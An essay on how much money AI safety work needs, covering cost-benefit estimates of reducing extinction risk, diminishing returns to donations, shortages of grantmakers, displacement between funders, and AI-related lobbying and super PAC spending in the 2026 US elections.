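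They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and that would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the case doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

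Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave the far future out of their analysis. Many longtermists, people particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, argue that extinction would be terrible mostly because it would prevent a vast number of future lives. A government that fully accepted this could justify extremely heavy taxes to make extinction very slightly less likely, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley also expect the extra spending to add little safety, because many precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10 percent chance that it destroys humanity if it does, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving the first chance lowers the total to 0.5 percent, but halving the second as well lowers it by only another 0.25 percentage points.

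This is a good argument for preventing catastrophes in general, but it doesn't show that AI safety should get hundreds of billions of dollars. Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion of costs, of which at most $10 billion, or $1 billion a year, is for AI safety and governance. They estimated that spending on the problem was less than $100 million a year when they wrote. The funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* now expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund every measure that passes the test, so they don't mean the $10 billion as a ceiling. But they don't say how much of the 0.1 or 0.5 points comes from AI work, and both figures are their own judgments.

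### What would the money buy?

If each life is valued at $10 million, lowering the chance of extinction by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points, is worth $340 billion to Americans. Spending one percent of US GDP, about $300 billion a year, would cost $3 trillion over a decade. To be worth that cost, it would have to lower the risk by about 9 basis points, for example from 1 percent to 0.91 percent. The donors' $1.85 billion for 2026 would have to lower the risk by only about 1 in 1.8 million, which seems much more likely.

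Under Jones's baseline assumptions, spending $3 trillion would lower the risk by only about 3 basis points, a third of the reduction needed to justify the spending. Under Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, spending $400 billion across three kinds of catastrophe would lower the risk by 10 to 50 basis points. Neither estimate comes from measuring what past safety spending achieved. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, but it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of (Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*).

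In Jones's formula, the first billion dollars is also hardly more useful than the hundredth, because even $100 billion is small next to a year's GDP. But society would probably take the best opportunities first. Suppose each doubling of yearly spending, kept up for ten years, lowers the risk by one basis point. This figure is invented to show how the answer depends on how much risk the money removes. Doubling the donors' $1.85 billion a year would cost another $18.5 billion over the decade and bring $340 billion of benefit. The next four doublings would also be worthwhile, at $37 billion, $74 billion, $148 billion and $296 billion, but the sixth would cost $592 billion, more than its benefit. Under this assumption, society should spend about $59 billion a year, which is 32 times what the donors expect to give in 2026 but only 0.2 percent of US GDP.

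If each doubling of spending lowered the risk by only a tenth of a basis point, it would be worth $34 billion. Only the first doubling, to $3.7 billion a year, would then pay for itself. At a twentieth of a basis point, there would be no reason to spend more than the present $1.85 billion. People who agree on the size of the risk and the value of a life can therefore still disagree about whether AI safety gets enough money, if they differ on how much extra spending would lower the risk.

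In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much larger figure by leaving out this uncertainty. They find that even on Yann LeCun's very low estimates of the risk, a society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid it. This assumes that the payment would eliminate the risk entirely. A patient might reasonably offer all her savings for a certain cure, but that doesn't tell her how much to spend on a treatment that may not work. They call present underinvestment "colossal", but this would follow only if extra money could remove a good part of the risk.

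### What people pay to avoid other disasters

In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025) discusses Jones's paper. She accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but doubts that road safety and Covid show how much people will pay to prevent extinction. People who stayed at home in 2020 mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing.

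Chevalier suggests asteroid defence as a closer comparison. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. She guesses that the US programme has halved the danger of an asteroid devastating the country, which lowers each American's risk of dying over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. The programme cost roughly $3 billion, so the United States paid about $750,000 per expected American life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark.

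If Americans place as low a value on protection from AI as their asteroid spending implies, Jones's rough estimate of 5 percent of GDP falls to 0.5 percent, which is still $150 billion a year for removing the whole 1 percent risk. But the low spending on asteroids may itself be a mistake. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60 percent of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, so the small budget doesn't show that they care little about it. Chevalier suggests that the public may find it hard to judge unlikely disasters, and she expects AI to be harder still because nobody knows the odds.

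Lashkari questions whether society might value the end of humanity differently from the sum of all the individual deaths. He also mentions outcomes that Jones's calculation leaves out because nobody dies, such as mass unemployment or a dangerous concentration of power. He suggests that people may dislike not knowing the odds and so prepare for the worst estimate they find plausible, which would justify spending more than Jones's method does. These criticisms give reasons to distrust Jones's exact figure, but they don't show that it is too high.

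### How large is the gap?

In October 2025 the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarised Jones's paper and compared its 1 to 8 percent of GDP with global spending of just over $100 million in 2024. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. The post concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. DT Next made a similar comparison and put actual spending at 0.03 percent of what Jones could justify.

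The $100 million figure was too low even for 2024, when Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million. The post's upper figure of $1.5 trillion was also wrong, because it is about 5 percent of US GDP, not 8. Donations have grown since then, so this table compares several yearly budgets with the $1.85 billion expected in 2026.

| Budget | Dollars per year | Multiple of listed donations |
|---|---|---|
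| Average of Jones's simulations, 8.1% of GDP | $2.4 trillion | about 1,300 |
| Jones's rough calculation, 5% of GDP | $1.5 trillion | about 810 |
| Jones's 1% of GDP | $300 billion | about 160 |
| The more modest figure in Jones's slides | $100 billion | about 54 |
| Shulman and Thornley's allowance for AI | up to $1 billion | about 0.5 |

At 1 percent of GDP, the shortfall is now a little over a factor of 100. The claim that it is more than a factor of 1,000 holds only for the average of Jones's simulations, the figure most directly affected by the mismatch of units. A multiple of 160 also exaggerates the gap because it leaves out the unknown amounts that companies and governments spend. If those came to $5 billion a year, the multiple would fall to about 44.

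Gilson quotes Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That is likely if each of the next few doublings of spending would remove even a small part of a 1 percent risk. But that doesn't mean the field could use 160 times as much money next year, or that a donor should give to it. A commenter on the forum post objected that, by GiveWell's estimates, some charities save a life for about $5,000, far less than the $10 million at which Jones values one. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was writing for governments, which don't choose between AI safety and such charities in this way.

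### Who would pay?

Donors couldn't pay for spending of 1 percent of GDP a year. At that rate, the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion holding would last less than seven months. Chevalier notes that Jones doesn't say who should do the spending, and suggests that each country's government could contribute in proportion to its GDP. But each government would be tempted to let the others pay. If the United States slowed its own AI development instead, a poorer country that badly wanted the economic gains might speed up. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it wouldn't be worth the cost for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

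At the end of his paper, Jones asks whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, should pay for safety research. Raising $300 billion a year this way would require a tax equal to 41 percent of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. A tax that large would also lead companies to buy far fewer chips and develop AI more slowly.

The economist Joshua Gans thinks slowing AI development is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI. In *i think we will be ok*, he predicts that this won't happen because AI is too valuable to the economy. If he is right, the real cost of safety is the economic growth people give up, and no research budget can substitute for a slowdown. He is probably too pessimistic about the alternatives, at least for misuse, since a vaccine or a pathogen detector protects people without slowing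 AI. But spending on safety is hard to separate from slowing development because, as Lashkari points out, most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies develop AI.

Companies could also reduce the risk by shifting computing power to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a company that starts with 50 percent of its computing power in research that makes AI more capable, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. If the company moves computing power from customers to safety, mostly in the early months, customers lose about two months' worth of service over an 18-month race. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is lower to begin with. The sacrifice is far smaller, relative to the reduction in risk, than in Jones's model, but the 75 percent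 is the same illustrative figure as in Gan's model of a race between companies.

Taking the computing power from capability research instead would give safety researchers more time, but customers would wait longer for better models. In Gan's model, this becomes the cheaper choice when capability research uses more than about 64 percent of the company's computing power. One leading AI company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. By that measure, the company should free up computing power for safety by developing its models more slowly, though a donor can't make that choice for it.

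## What does one more donated dollar achieve now?

Even if society spends too little on AI safety, an extra dollar probably achieves less now than it did in 2024. Grantmakers try to fund the best projects first, and they have far more money than they had then. The size of the drop depends on how quickly good projects run out and how other funders respond to the donation.

### How quickly do returns fall?

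Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems. In an example of his, which comes up in the discussion of *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder to solve than the one before. If the easiest costs $1 million, the first 14 cost about $20 million, the next 14 about $39 million and the 14 after that about $77 million. Each batch does the same good for twice the price, so the total good grows roughly with the logarithm of funding:

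total good = k × ln(funding)

good done by the next dollar = k ÷ funding

The constant k reflects how good the field's funding opportunities are. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments are growing about sixfold, from $168 million in 2024 to over $1 billion in 2026. On this curve, its next dollar now does about a sixth as much good as it did in 2024.

Cotton-Barratt's evidence includes the number of newly approved drugs in the United States, which has risen roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially. He calls the law a first approximation and expects it to fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher, and near the end, when they may be lower. One study he cites found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in young ones, though it counted leading researchers instead of measuring results.

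How fast returns fall depends on how many projects are only slightly worse than the best ones. Suppose a grantmaker halves its funding bar. If the projects above the bar can then absorb twice as much money in total, the total good grows with the logarithm of funding. If they can absorb four times as much, returns fall more slowly, and the total good grows with the square root of funding. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* covers all such cases with one formula, in which the good done by the next dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ funding^η, and a higher η means returns fall faster.

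| η | Money that projects can absorb after the bar halves | Good done by the next dollar at $1bn, compared with $168m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 6.3 times as much | 51% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 4 times as much | 41% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 2 times as much | 17% |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 3% |

According to the same essay, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) used 0.375 for GiveWell's charities in 2021, and tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. In the comments, Cotton-Barratt still found the logarithmic curve natural for research breakthroughs, but thought funders might find "lots and lots of opportunities to fund mediocre research". Returns would then fall slowly once the money had reached the mediocre projects.

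The result also depends on which funding is included in the formula. The sixfold increase is for one funder over two years. If AI companies and governments spent $2 billion a year on similar work in 2025 and 2026, total funding including the listed donors rose only from about $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion, and the good done by the next dollar fell by a third. Including past spending gives a similar fall. If the field had already spent $3.5 billion, roughly the total recorded in Manifund's database since 2007, spending another $1.85 billion would reduce the good done by the next dollar by 35 percent.

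### What could offset the fall

These calculations hold k fixed. Funding for the whole field has grown about 200-fold since 2017, so on a fixed logarithmic curve a dollar today would do half a percent of the good it did then. But much of the work that donors now fund wasn't possible in 2017. For example, nobody could pay a team to study how a language model breaks into a company's computers, because no language model could do it.

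If the number of good projects at every level of quality triples, k triples. If solving each problem also becomes twice as valuable because the danger is closer, k becomes six times as large, which offsets the effect of a sixfold increase in funding.

There are probably somewhat more good safety projects to fund than before. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that more qualified researchers wanted to work on safety, that AI had given them better tools, and that there was more political appetite for advocacy. The work has probably also become somewhat more urgent, since transformative AI may be only a few years away. Coefficient Giving pointed out in September 2026 that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. But nobody has measured whether the number of good projects has tripled, and urgency doesn't make every project more valuable.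 A five-year scholarship, for example, is worth less if the danger is two years away than if it is further off.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in *Despite billions of extra funding* (2021) that new opportunities can maintain the value of the next dollar as funding grows. For donors concerned with the long term, he added, extra money lowers that value only if it exceeds what people already expected the field to receive. In global health, where the effects are easier to measure, GiveWell's bar for funding a charity had been around 10 times the value of giving cash to poor people. As funding grew, Open Philanthropy expected the bar to fall by 20 to 30 percent, to 7 or 8 times, which still made the charities very cost-effective.

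AI safety can also remain a good use of donations after a large fall in what another dollar achieves. In the previous section's invented example, each doubling of the donors' $1.85 billion a year, kept up for ten years, lowered the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Another dollar would then produce about $27 of benefit to Americans, or about $2.70 if each doubling lowered the risk by only a tenth as much.

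For any one organisation, returns may fall in jumps rather than smoothly. A research group with two excellent applicants and money for one can do a lot with another salary. Once it has hired both, the next $200,000 may pay for a much weaker candidate or go unspent. Returns also depend on whether the group expects the money. *Returns functions and funding gaps* suggests that a group expecting a large sum can take more risks, while small, unexpected gifts will probably go to the least valuable activity on its list. A donor who plans to give $10,000 a year for three years may therefore do more good by telling the group in advance.

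### Money waiting for staff

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser warned that money was going unused for lack of grantmakers. He said a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. His teams often hired fewer people than planned, and they had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

Muehlhauser was trying to recruit people, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage. But four months later, Coefficient Giving still said staff time was the main limit on its impact. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles in mid-October, though the organisation may have been between hiring rounds.

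Coefficient Giving's AI safety staff have a heavy workload. Manifund estimates that there are 75 of them, including a share of the organisation's support staff. To give away $1 billion in a year, each has to allocate an average of about $6,700 per working hour. Carl Shulman, who was a consultant for the organisation, estimated in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* (2016) that its staff were then allocating well over $1,000 an hour.

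Coefficient Giving has tried to use its staff's time more efficiently. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Shorter investigations should let each grantmaker fund more projects, though they may also miss problems that longer ones would catch.

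Fewer checks won't help much if nobody has proposed the right project. Muehlhauser's teams increasingly look for a gap, find someone to fill it and help that person start an organisation. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. He listed dozens of projects that somebody should start, including a scorecard for rating AI companies and more specialised auditors. These projects need founders before they can use donations.

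If an unfilled grantmaking job delays $30 million in grants by a year, the field loses only part of that money's value. Suppose the delay reduces it by a fifth. The loss is then equivalent to $6 million, which is still far more than most people could donate. Someone who would be good at the job could probably do more by taking it than by donating part of their salary from another job.

Because grantmakers are scarce, adding money to a pool that is already waiting to be granted achieves little for now. A donor who investigates a project herself supplies the attention that the large funders lack. This may be most useful for small grants, where *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes the lack of grantmakers as especially serious. A foundation that has to give away $30 million per employee can't spend a week on a $20,000 application.

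### Five groups that could use more

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has also worked as a temporary grantmaker, was the commenter who told Muehlhauser that five groups could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Palisade and Apollo study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. Alexander thought Coefficient Giving would consider the extra spending good on balance, but said he hadn't thought the list through and meant it only as a proof of concept. The combined $50 million would be about 5 percent of Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants for the year.

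Alexander also compared Coefficient Giving with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks people who know the field to investigate applicants for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if the job is too hard for part-time evaluators, the fund does more harm than good and should stop. He couldn't see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient Giving was desperate for grantmakers and these five groups still needed money.

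Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups. Each of the four reasons he gave for funding gaps at good ones means something different for a donor.

- **The group wants other funders.** Money from elsewhere is scarcer, so a gift from someone else may be worth more than another dollar from Coefficient Giving.
- **The extra work falls below the bar.** A gift does less good than Coefficient Giving's next-best grant.
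- **The group has only recently found a use for more money.** Coefficient Giving funded it not long ago and can't investigate every grantee again every few months. A gift could do as much good as Coefficient Giving's own grants until the next review.
- **The group is in the queue.** A gift lets it start sooner, but may partly replace a grant that it would have received later.

Alexander and Muehlhauser disagreed partly because they used different tests. Alexander asked whether another $10 million would do more good than harm, while Muehlhauser asked whether it would do more good than Coefficient Giving's other options. A group could easily pass the first test and fail the second. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can therefore be useful even if Coefficient Giving has good reasons not to fill every funding gap the fund finds.

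They were also partly talking about different jobs. As far as Muehlhauser knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund chose almost entirely among people who had applied, whereas his new hires would spend most of their time on strategy and creating organisations. He knew of unfavourable information about some of the fund's grantees and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have chosen them. But this doesn't fully answer Alexander, because if some of the five groups were only waiting for a review, a few temporary evaluators could have shortened the queue.

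A donor can find out which reason applies by asking the group. A group that says it could use another $1 million should be able to say how it would spend the money, when Coefficient Giving last reviewed it, and whether Coefficient Giving declined to fund the same work.

### Why rejection rates prove little

The website grantmaking.ai, which Manifund hosts, distributed $1 million in July 2026. It funded 33 of 581 applications, or just under 6 percent, at an average of about $30,000 each. The low acceptance rate alone does not prove that AI safety is short of money.

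A grant round's rejection rate depends on how many people apply as well as on how many good projects lack funding. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026) invited individuals without a legal entity to apply, including people who wanted to change careers. The comments on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) show that the organisers began accepting several applications from the same account after someone asked. They had also fixed the budget in advance, so twice as many applicants would have raised the rejection rate even if none of the additional projects had been worth funding.

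Applicants can also apply to several funders. If 100 founders each apply to five funders and each gets one grant, the funders will have rejected 80 percent of the applications even though every founder got funded.

The Alignment Project had a similar acceptance rate to the grantmaking.ai round, although its budget was more than 30 times as large. Its first round funded 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to the AI Security Institute, so at most 7.5 percent succeeded. Reviewers shortlisted 101 proposals for full applications, and about three-fifths of those got money.

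The reviewers' opinions are better evidence of a funding gap than the number of rejections. In the grantmaking.ai round, they endorsed 91 applications and screened out 143. If all 33 winners were among the 91, another 58 had an endorsement but no grant. Funding those 58 at the average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million, roughly a thousandth of what donors expect to give to the field in 2026. This suggests that small projects faced a funding gap that a few wealthy donors could have closed. Some of the 58 may since have found money elsewhere.

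The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also recommended more funding than it expected. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports recommendations of $34.33 million, compared with an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The same happened in 2026, as an earlier section described. This suggests that the evaluators still saw projects worth funding when they reached the original budget, but the totals also depend on how much the donors are willing to give.

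Past cuts show which projects are close to the funding bar. After FTX collapsed, the Long-Term Future Fund had less money and raised its bar. Bergal (2023) estimated in *April 2023* that the new bar would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022, which were the grants its last dollars had paid for. Meanwhile, applications to the fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023.

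A small grant can occasionally matter a great deal. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how four people gave $143,000 through Manifund in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the organisation that received Coefficient Giving's record $160 million grant. Manifund uses this example to raise money and chose it because it was a success. To know what an average early grant achieves, a donor would also need to know about the groups that closed and how easily Timaeus could have raised the $143,000 elsewhere.

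### When a gift frees another funder's money

An excellent project can be a poor choice for a donor if her gift displaces another funder's money. Suppose a research group does 10 units of good per dollar, and Coefficient Giving's marginal grant does 4. A donor gives the group $100,000 that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have given it. The group's budget is the same as it would have been without her, and Coefficient Giving has $100,000 more to spend on its marginal grant. Her gift therefore does 4 units of good per dollar, however good the group is, or only 3 if the freed money loses a quarter of its value before a grantmaker can allocate it. She would have done more good by funding a project worth 5 units per dollar that no one else would have paid for.

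Todd thinks small donors should find displacement encouraging. His example was a $1,000 gift to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which had received $11 million from Open Philanthropy. Either the center has $1,000 more to spend, or Open Philanthropy gives it $1,000 less next time and spends the money elsewhere. In both cases the gift does about as much good as Open Philanthropy's last $1,000, and the donor needs no research staff.

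Shulman made the same argument five years earlier and called the good done by the large funder's marginal dollar a lower bound on what a small donor's dollar can achieve. A donor who can't find anything better can give to one of the funder's grantees and ask the funder to reduce its own grant by the same amount. The value of that donation then depends on how much good the funder does with the freed money. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy tried to move money within its global health and wellbeing work until another dollar would do equal good in every area. A funder with too few staff can't fully follow this rule because it doesn't have time to look at every option.

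To do more good per dollar than the large funder, a donor needs some reason why the funder has left a good opportunity open. Shulman offered several. A controversial grant might damage a foundation's work in other fields, while an individual has less to lose. A group that depends on one funder may seem to speak for that funder. Someone with $100,000 to give can also spend more time per dollar deciding where to give it than a foundation can.

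Few people giving $1,000 have time for that much research, so Shulman recommended donor lotteries. A hundred people each put in $1,000, and the winner decides where all $100,000 goes. Each person still directs $1,000 on average, but only the winner has to do the research.

In *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) thinks an independent donor who is funding something Open Philanthropy would happily fund should ideally look for something better. He says his own family has mostly given to pooled funds because comparing projects takes a lot of work.

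### Can outside donors do two to five times better?

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving said it could typically point outside donors to opportunities that were "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The estimate appears in an appeal for more funders, which gives four reasons for it but no calculation.

Good Ventures chooses not to fund some good projects, such as certain conservative groups that work on AI policy. Many organisations also need a wider mix of funders. A group working on European policy, for example, benefits from having recognisably European donors. These reasons could easily support a multiple of two or more, because they explain why good projects are still available.

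The other two reasons are weaker support for the number. Coefficient Giving says other donors can correct its blind spots. This is plausible, since it wished it had moved sooner into technical safety research, where the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already giving. But it can't easily recommend a project it has overlooked. It also says the whole field is underfunded. If so, every dollar is worth more, including Good Ventures' own, and the ratio between the value of another donor's dollar and one of Good Ventures' stays the same.

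If an outside gift of one dollar brings in an extra dollar from Good Ventures, the match less than doubles the gift's value, because Good Ventures' dollar would have done some good elsewhere. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal dollar does 1 unit of good, and the group receiving both dollars does v units per dollar. Together the two dollars do 2v units, so the donor's gift adds 2v − 1. If the group is only as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, the gift adds 1 unit. For the gift to add 2 units, the group has to be one and a half times as good as the marginal grant, and for it to add 5, three times as good. The match is worth more if Good Ventures' dollar would otherwise have stayed in an account.

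Coefficient Giving had an interest in attracting donors, which is a reason for caution here. It was advising more than 20 in the field and inviting others who give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. But it was also admitting that other people's money could do more than its main partner's. That general claim is more convincing than the figures for how much more.

The claim may also be out of date. By Manifund's count, Coefficient Giving's AI grants will grow about 2.4-fold between 2025 and 2026, while donations from all the other listed funders will grow about 5.4-fold. If outside donors and Coefficient Giving fund separate sets of projects, each with logarithmic returns, the value of the next outside dollar has fallen faster. The claimed multiple of 2 to 5 would then shrink to between 0.9 and 2.3, or to between 1.6 and 4.1 with the more cautious forecasts for the other funders. Both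 calculations probably overstate the growth of outside funding, because Manifund has no 2025 figure for Astralis.

These calculations are rough, and the new outside money isn't equally useful to every group. An organisation that wants to depend less on Moskovitz gains little from the $29 million he gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One that investigates AI companies may not want money from the OpenAI Foundation. For groups like these, a dollar from an independent donor could still be worth several times Good Ventures' marginal dollar, especially in advocacy, where the source of the money affects how people receive the message. For a technical research group that several large funders already support, the two dollars are probably worth about the same.

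A small donor can sometimes check for this advantage directly. In 2025, many applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund took part of their money as a matching pledge, which pays out only when other people give. The announcement gives example rates of 50 cents, $1 and $3 for each outside dollar. A group with such a pledge can tell a donor the rate and how much is unclaimed. At the $3 rate, a $1,000 gift brings in $3,000 in matching money, as long as no one else would have claimed it before the pledge ran out.

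## Which kinds of AI safety work still lack money?

A donor who thinks AI safety has plenty of money overall can still look for work that hardly anyone funds. Political advocacy is the most common suggestion. A 2026 appeal urged donors to give smaller sums to groups that lobby for AI laws instead of larger sums to research charities. The appeal argued that a safety technique protects people only if companies use it, and that many companies will skip one that slows them down unless the law requires it.

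In the United States, research charities are usually 501(c)(3) organisations. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but these charities can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, but gifts to it aren't deductible.

### Is the lobbying gap real?

The appeal said that the AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. The larger figure is about right for AI-related lobbying, but not all of that money came from the AI industry. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, but their clients came from every industry and some opposed AI companies. The Recording Industry Association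 of America, for example, which wants to protect musicians' copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million. If a filing listed AI alongside other issues, the analysis counted the whole fee. It left out lobbyists whom companies employ directly, so it also missed some of the industry's spending.

More than 3,500 people lobbied on AI in 2025, 30 percent of them for software and services companies, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. If those companies also paid 30 percent of the fees, they spent about $39 million, still more than 100 times the appeal's $310,000.

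Comparing one organisation with another is fairer. OpenAI spent just under $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. That is nearly ten times the $310,000. Meta spent $26.29 million, but that covers every issue it lobbies on. Other safety groups lobbied too. The Center for AI Policy reported spending $74,165 in the second quarter of 2025, according to the website Legis1, or about $300,000 a year at that rate. The gap was large on any of these measures, but the appeal's ratio of more than 300 to one exaggerates it.

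### The 2026 elections

Much more political money arrived in 2026. Two rival networks spent it mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First wants stricter AI rules. It includes three super PACs and Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) that Anthropic supports, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

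| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | over $63m (its own figure) | at least $54m |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races not yet called |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15m for him | $8m against him |

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker with a lower total of $79 million for AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races. The higher figures may include state races and other costs.

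The safety side therefore spent about as much as its main opponent, and about 200 times the appeal's figure for the biggest safety 501(c)(4) the year before. The industry also had other political money. Meta planned to spend $65 million on super PACs for state elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a large technology investment firm, gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Only about $50 million of that went to Leading the Future. The industry still had more political money, but the safety side was no longer nearly penniless.

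### What did the money achieve?

Public First spent nearly a quarter of its money on Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The two networks may therefore have spent $23 million on a race whose outcome made little difference to AI policy.

The win rates in the table don't help much in judging the spending, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election filings from shortly before the vote, found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Winners may also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

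Public First can point to two more promising results, the elections of Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California. But the group will find it harder to pass a federal law than its opponents will to block one. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

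By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than pro-AI spending. If he is right, a donor might now do more by helping sympathetic members write good laws than by paying to elect another one.

Advocacy can also backfire. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of hiring liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026). Democrats won many races in 2026 by campaigning against big technology companies. If the public comes to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, it will be harder to win the Republican votes that a law is likely to need.

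Michael Dickens favours advocacy but raises several of these problems in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). He thinks the state laws that Bores and Wiener sponsored are much too weak to prevent extinction. He worries that some safety lobbyists could encourage an arms race by warning Congress that a rival country might reach advanced AI first. He also finds lobbying hard to evaluate, because most information about its effects comes from lobbyists themselves.

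### Why large funders hold back

The law makes it harder for large funders to support advocacy. A private foundation can give to a 501(c)(4) group only for nonpartisan work, and must follow extra rules to check how the group spends the money. Most donor-advised funds, which hold money that people have already given to charity and let them recommend grants later, can't give much to these groups either. Dickens keeps most of his charitable money in such a fund, so he can't use that money to support political groups.

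A controversial grant can also hurt a foundation's reputation and damage its other work. Coefficient Giving gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan 501(c)(4), in 2024, but the appeal reports finding no other large grant of this kind. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund partly blamed its closure on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and "policy-adjacent work".

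Some large donors are less cautious. Jaan Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits for AI and off-switches, all of which governments would have to impose. But in 2026, staff at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he helps to finance, asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose overall effect was in dispute. The staff also declined to process some applications that the fund's own evaluators had recommended.

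US law caps what one person can give to a candidate or an ordinary political committee, so a billionaire can't fill the gap alone. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation told Dickens that its political committee depended on small donors for this reason.

### What the tax deduction is worth

The loss of the tax deduction is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a research charity. Since 2026, gifts up to 0.5 percent of a donor's income have brought no federal deduction, which rules out the first $25,000. The other $975,000 saves her up to 35 percent in tax, or $341,250:

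$1,000,000 − 35% × ($1,000,000 − $25,000) = $658,750

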